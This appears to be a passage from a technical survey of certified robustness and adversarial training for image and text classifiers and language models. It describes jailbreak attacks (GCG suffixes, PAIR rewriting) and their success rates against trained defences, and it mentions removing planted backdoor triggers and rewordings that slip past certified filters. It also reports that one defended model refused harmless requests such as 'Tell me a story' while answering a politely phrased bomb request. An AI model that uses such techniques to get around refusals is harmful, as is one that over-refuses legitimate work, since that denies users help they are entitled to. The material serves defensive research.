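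The main argument for norm balls is that the alternatives have problems. A proof needs an exact definition of which pictures mean the same thing, and no one can write one down. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker could fool both networks at once. This is a good reason to start from norm balls, but it does not show that doing so will lead to security against the changes people care about. The MNIST experiment shows that enlarging the ball can make a network worse.

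They argue that certification ends the cycle in which stronger attacks break each new defence, at least for attackers who stay in the ball. They also extend the earlier argument about well-separated classes to fast certificates, since an accurate classifier with a suitable Lipschitz constant exists for such data. As before, this does not show that anyone can train such a classifier.

Cullen and colleagues mostly object to how researchers present certificates. They argue that a partial guarantee is not always better than none, because the word "guarantee" can lead users to drop other protections, which may make the whole system less secure. They also argue that researchers should state the limits now, even if certificates are still research tools for experts, because managers and other non-specialists will also act on the claims.

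They set out their proposals as open questions for the field:

- **Use:** How should a certificate feed into the rest of an organisation's security, such as human review and other checks?
- **Cost:** How do the methods compare in time, memory and how well they run in parallel? The verification competition makes such comparisons, but not for smoothing or Lipschitz methods.
- **Testing:** Do results on standard image sets carry over to real uses? An ℓ2 radius of 2 may contain no other real example in one data set and all of them in another.
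- **Coverage:** Can one system combine certificates for several norms, or for changes that no norm describes?
- **Other models:** How can certificates extend beyond classifiers, for example to systems that learn by trial and error?
- **Code:** Who will write and check software that is reliable enough to deploy?

They point to OpenDP for the last of these. OpenDP is an open library for differential privacy whose contributors check both code and proofs. Researchers working on deploying differential privacy found rounding errors missing from the theory years before Voráček and Hein found the same kind of error in smoothing.

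## Language models and other text classifiers

An attacker can change a pixel's brightness by 1/255, but can change a word only by replacing it. One replacement can reverse the meaning of a text, as when "now" becomes "not", so a limit on the number of changed words does not guarantee that the true label stays the same. A classifier of film reviews picks one of two labels, but a language model writes text of any length, so whoever tests it must decide which answers count as errors.

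Language models split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and convert each token into a list of numbers, called its word vector or embedding. Researchers use three main substitutes for the norm ball:

- **Synonym sets:** the attacker may replace every word with any word from a fixed list for that position.
- **Edit limits:** the attacker may change at most k tokens, but in any way.
- **Embedding balls:** the attacker may move each token's vector by at most ε.

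Synonym sets and edit limits describe real texts, whereas most points in an embedding ball do not correspond to any text, and a small ball may contain no token except the original. The advantage of embedding balls is that gradients and bounds work on them as they do on images.

### Interval bounds over synonym sets

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues allowed each word up to eight substitutes, chosen using word vectors that keep antonyms far apart. They excluded substitutes that made the text much less probable according to a language model. Even so, the median film review in the IMDB data set has 10^31 variants, far too many to try.

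Jia and colleagues use IBP to compute their certificate. For each entry of a word's vector, the program finds the smallest and largest values among the permitted substitutes. These ranges define a box containing all the substitutes' vectors, which IBP passes through the network. The team added interval rules for multiplication and softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities), so the method also works for recurrent networks and attention.

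A box can include points far from any real word. Suppose the small network from the earlier sections reads a one-word text with vector (0.5, 0), and the permitted substitutes have vectors (0.9, 0) and (0.3, 0.6). The margins are 1, 1 and 0.1, so no substitution causes an error. But the smallest box around the three points contains (0.9, 0.6), where the margin is −0.2, so no sound verifier can certify the box.

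Jia and colleagues reduce this problem by passing each word vector through a trained layer before drawing the box. In the example, drawing the box around the values of the hidden units instead puts h1 between 0.5 and 0.9 and h2 between 0 and 0.9. The margin is then at least 0.1, and this bound is exact.

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) replaces the box with a simplex, the region spanned by a set of corner points, and covers changes to characters as well as words. A simplex suits a limit on the number of edits. If the attacker may change up to k tokens, one corner is the original text. Each possible single change gives another corner, found by moving k times as far from the original in the direction of that change. Every text with at most k changes lies inside the simplex. The first layer's weighted sums reach their extremes at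 the corners, so exact bounds on them are easy to compute. For the one-word example, this again gives a margin of at least 0.1.

Jia and colleagues trained networks on the IBP bound and then attacked them with a search for harmful substitutions. SNLI, the other data set, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows accuracy under attack, in per cent:

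| Training | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 41 |
| Adding altered texts to the training data | 35 | 71 |
| IBP training | 75 | 75 |

These are upper bounds on robust accuracy, but the IBP-trained networks also have certificates on a large share of the test texts. Those networks were small, and when *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried IBP on BERT, a widely used transformer, the intervals grew so fast with depth that they certified nothing.

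### Votes over altered texts

Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it needs only a model's predictions. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) notes that smoothing certificates also work for models that read characters or pieces of words. Words are discrete, so the noisy copies of a text contain random substitutions or deletions instead of Gaussian noise.

Random substitution creates each copy by replacing every word with a random choice from a set of related words. If the attacker swaps a word for one whose set shares nine of its ten members, the two distributions of copies overlap by 90%. After three such swaps they overlap by 0.9³ ≈ 73%, so no class can lose more than 27% of the votes. But if the attacker can swap every word in a 100-word text, the overlap falls to 0.9^100, or about 0.003%, so the certificate fails. The sets therefore have to be nearly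 identical for all words that can replace each other.

SAFER, a defense against word substitutions, has to connect many words with unrelated meanings, which lowers its accuracy on unaltered text. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that this accuracy fell from 96% to 82% while SAFER gained some robustness. The paper's own method, CISS, certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews against word substitutions, about seven points more than the next best method on each.

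Random deletion can certify a text classifier's prediction against a limited number of edits. Suppose the classifier votes on many copies of a 100-word text, each of which keeps ten random words and blanks out the rest. If an attacker replaces two words, about 81% of the copies contain neither of them, so at most 19% of the votes can change. A class with more than 69% of the votes therefore keeps its majority. With six replacements, the class needs about 98% of the votes. Seven replacements could affect more than half of the copies, so no certificate is possible.

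The argument holds for any replacement words, including ones that reverse the text's meaning. It may therefore prove that a classifier keeps a label that is no longer correct, as happens with large norm balls on MNIST.

### Long contexts in recurrent models

Most certificates for text cover inputs of a given length, and their cost grows with that length. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, asked when IBP still works if any amount of text may come before the document. They studied recurrent models, which read one token at a time and keep a state of fixed size. In Mamba, a recent design of this type, each number h in the state changes by the rule

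h_new = a·h + u,

where a is between 0 and 1, and both a and u depend on the latest tokens. IBP needs only the previous range of h, so its cost per token is constant.

The bounds' usefulness depends on how well their shape fits the update. Xie and Alanwar tested disks and zonotopes as well as boxes. A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed directions, each scaled by any factor from −1 to 1. It can capture dependencies between values that a box misses. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses zonotopes around word vectors to try to certify fairness.

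| How the state changes | Models | Boxes | Other shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each number shrinks separately | Mamba, minGRU, S4D with real numbers | Add no looseness from step to step | Zonotopes are often tighter, but not always |
| Pairs of numbers rotate | S4D with complex numbers | Can grow without limit | Disks stay within a factor of π/2 of the true radius |
| Gates depend on the state | LSTM, GRU | Fail after a few dozen tokens | Zonotopes last for hundreds of tokens |

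Rotation loosens interval bounds because a rotated box needs a larger upright box around it. In one of Xie and Alanwar's examples, the state rotates by 45 degrees and shrinks to 85% of its length at every step. Each new coordinate is 0.6 times the sum or difference of the old ones, so the existing interval widths grow by a factor of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. If each input can vary by ε, the true state's length never exceeds about 4.7ε, but after 50 steps the box extends more than 20,000ε in each direction.

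In trained complex S4D models, the box bounds for changes of 10^−8 to every embedding value also overflowed on almost every document once the context reached 1,024 tokens. Disk bounds certified 89% of the documents in one such model and 93.5% in another, even in the limit of an infinitely long context.

Ordinary robust training on 512-token reviews can lower the robust loss of Mamba and minGRU, a simplified GRU, by making their state change more slowly, which doesn't remove the uncertainty an attacker can cause in longer texts. Suppose a state h follows h_new = a·h + (1 − a)·v, and an attacker can move v by up to r. After n tokens, the uncertainty in h is (1 − a^n)·r. With a = 0.9999, this is only 5% of r after 512 tokens, but it approaches r as the context gets longer.

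Xie and Alanwar fixed this by adding to the training loss a bound that covers every context length. They used IMDB reviews and synonym sets much like those of Jia and colleagues. The context was any number of copies of a fixed neutral passage, and the attacker could substitute words independently in each copy and in the review. With a limit on how long the state retains information, minGRU networks reached 83.7% clean accuracy and were certifiably robust on 72.2% of reviews for every number of copies, only 2.8 points less than with no context. Mamba kept 99% of its certificates, but its clean accuracy fell below 78% in two of three training runs.

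Certificates for more varied contexts are much weaker. When the context could be one neutral token repeated any number of times, the prediction provably stayed the same on 75.7% of reviews for the minGRU networks and 85.5% for the Mamba networks. When the context could be any sequence drawn from eight tokens, no reviews were certified for either type of network. All the models had two layers, and those trained in the ordinary way had no certificates against synonym substitution.

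### Adversarial training on word vectors

Chat models usually learn to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the refusal. Adversarial training can use jailbreaks as its attacked inputs, but searching for them token by token takes a lot of computation. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, instead perturb the word vectors of the prompt. Ten gradient steps look for a perturbation δ, limited in ℓ2 norm for each token, that makes a particular harmful answer more likely. The model then trains to lower

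−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ).

This is the min-max idea with a targeted attacker. A model could also lower this loss by refusing every request, so the method, CAT, adds an ordinary training loss on harmless conversations. Another version, CAPO, needs no such conversations. It compares the two log-probabilities with those of the original model and trains toward a fixed gap, which discourages the model from changing more than necessary.

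R2D2, an earlier method, trains on suffixes found by GCG, a gradient-guided search over tokens. R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the model for each prompt it attacks, compared with 20 for CAT or CAPO. One weight update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT or CAPO, and a full CAPO training run used about 300 times fewer passes than R2D2.

The perturbed vectors do not correspond to real prompts, so it was unclear whether training on them would help against real jailbreaks. It did in most tests, on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the prompt, succeeded on 40% of requests against the R2D2 model and 10% against the same type of model trained with CAT. Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO resisted all the attacks in the main comparison, but PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-mini and Mistral when they were trained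 with CAT. Fine-tuning with the CAPO loss but no perturbations did not improve robustness, so the improvement came from the perturbations.

Each test used only 40 requests. Even if none succeeded, the true success rate of the same attacks could be as high as 7% (at 95% confidence). Later, stronger tests have also lowered the reported robustness of many language-model defences.

The main side effect of adversarial training is that models refuse harmless requests. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered a polite request for bomb-making instructions, apparently because its harmful training examples were mostly blunt commands. CAT and CAPO refused far fewer harmless requests, though Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that these models were also sensitive to style. Standard knowledge tests can miss this problem because they usually omit chat formatting, and the model refuses less without it.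 Scores on these tests also fell somewhat, and training with larger perturbations made models more robust but less useful.

Latent adversarial training perturbs the hidden activations between layers instead of the word vectors. Xhonneux and colleagues describe Casper and colleagues' version as using perturbations that raise the ordinary loss without aiming at a particular harmful answer. In some cases it helped a model forget triggers planted in its training data. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which adds some token-level attacks to embedding-space training while using a similar amount of compute.

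None of these methods gives a certificate. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves an error bound for altered prompts, and the bound improves as the training perturbations get larger, but the proof covers only a simplified, linear transformer.

### Guarantees for large models

Certificates for GPT-type models so far cover only very small changes. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, on 50 inputs. They checked whether the most likely next token stayed the same when every embedding value could change by up to 0.002. Their method, which passes curved sets similar to zonotopes through the model, certified 45 inputs when it compared that token with only the 19 next most likely tokens, and 20 inputs when it used the full vocabulary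 of about 50,000.

A change of 0.002 is at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the result does not cover replacing even one word. The result is also not fully proved, because the method estimates its approximation error from samples and doubles the estimate. A proved bound exists but is looser. Attacks found no false certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a small version of BERT, but that is only empirical evidence.

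Changes deep inside a model are easier to certify. Without the final normalisation step, the logits of a GPT-type model are linear in its last hidden vector. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses this to compute an exact ℓ∞ radius, which is the smallest value over all other tokens t of

(margin over t) / ‖u_y − u_t‖₁,

where u_y and u_t are the output weights for the predicted token and for t. This is a real proof for a GPT-2-sized circuit on one prompt at a time, but it covers changes to the last hidden vector and not to the prompt. The NeuralSAT team is also working on GPT models. Ladner and colleagues list its ZonoGPT, a proposed way to represent sets of inputs for verifying large ones.

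Smoothing can handle larger models, at least when the attacker changes an image. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, apply it to models that take an image and a text prompt and write an answer. They add Gaussian noise to the image, keep the prompt fixed, and use another language model to sort the answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless. The usual theorem then guarantees that the majority class stays the same for every image change within the certified ℓ2 radius. They leave changes to the prompt's characters or words for future work.

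Seferis and colleagues prove that the certificate remains valid if the judge is wrong equally often on both classes, and less than half the time. It can fail if the errors fall mostly on one class. Suppose 48% of the answers are harmless, and the judge labels all of these correctly but also labels 5% of the harmful ones as harmless. It then labels 50.6% of all answers as harmless, so with enough samples the system certifies "harmless" although most answers are harmful.

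Generating 100,000 answers for one image would take far too long. Seferis and colleagues argue that 100 to 1,000 times fewer are enough, with little loss in certified radius on average. The loss is larger when the vote is nearly unanimous. With the usual failure probability of 0.001, 100 unanimous answers certify a radius of 1.5σ, compared with 3.8σ for 100,000.

One can put a small certified filter in front of a large model instead of certifying the large model itself. Ladner and colleagues describe two such filters, both sentence classifiers from the 2026 verification competition. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. For each sentence, the designers generated variants with changed characters, changed words and new phrasing. They used an existing model, Sentence-BERT, to convert the variants to vectors of 30 numbers,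 then computed the smallest box containing those vectors. The verifier has to prove that the filter gives every point in the box the right label.

The filters have only 128 hidden units, and each of the 1,080 checks had a 20-second limit. Each proof covers the generated variants and any other sentence whose vector falls in the box. It does not cover Sentence-BERT itself, so an attacker could still look for a rewording whose vector falls outside the box and gets past the filter.
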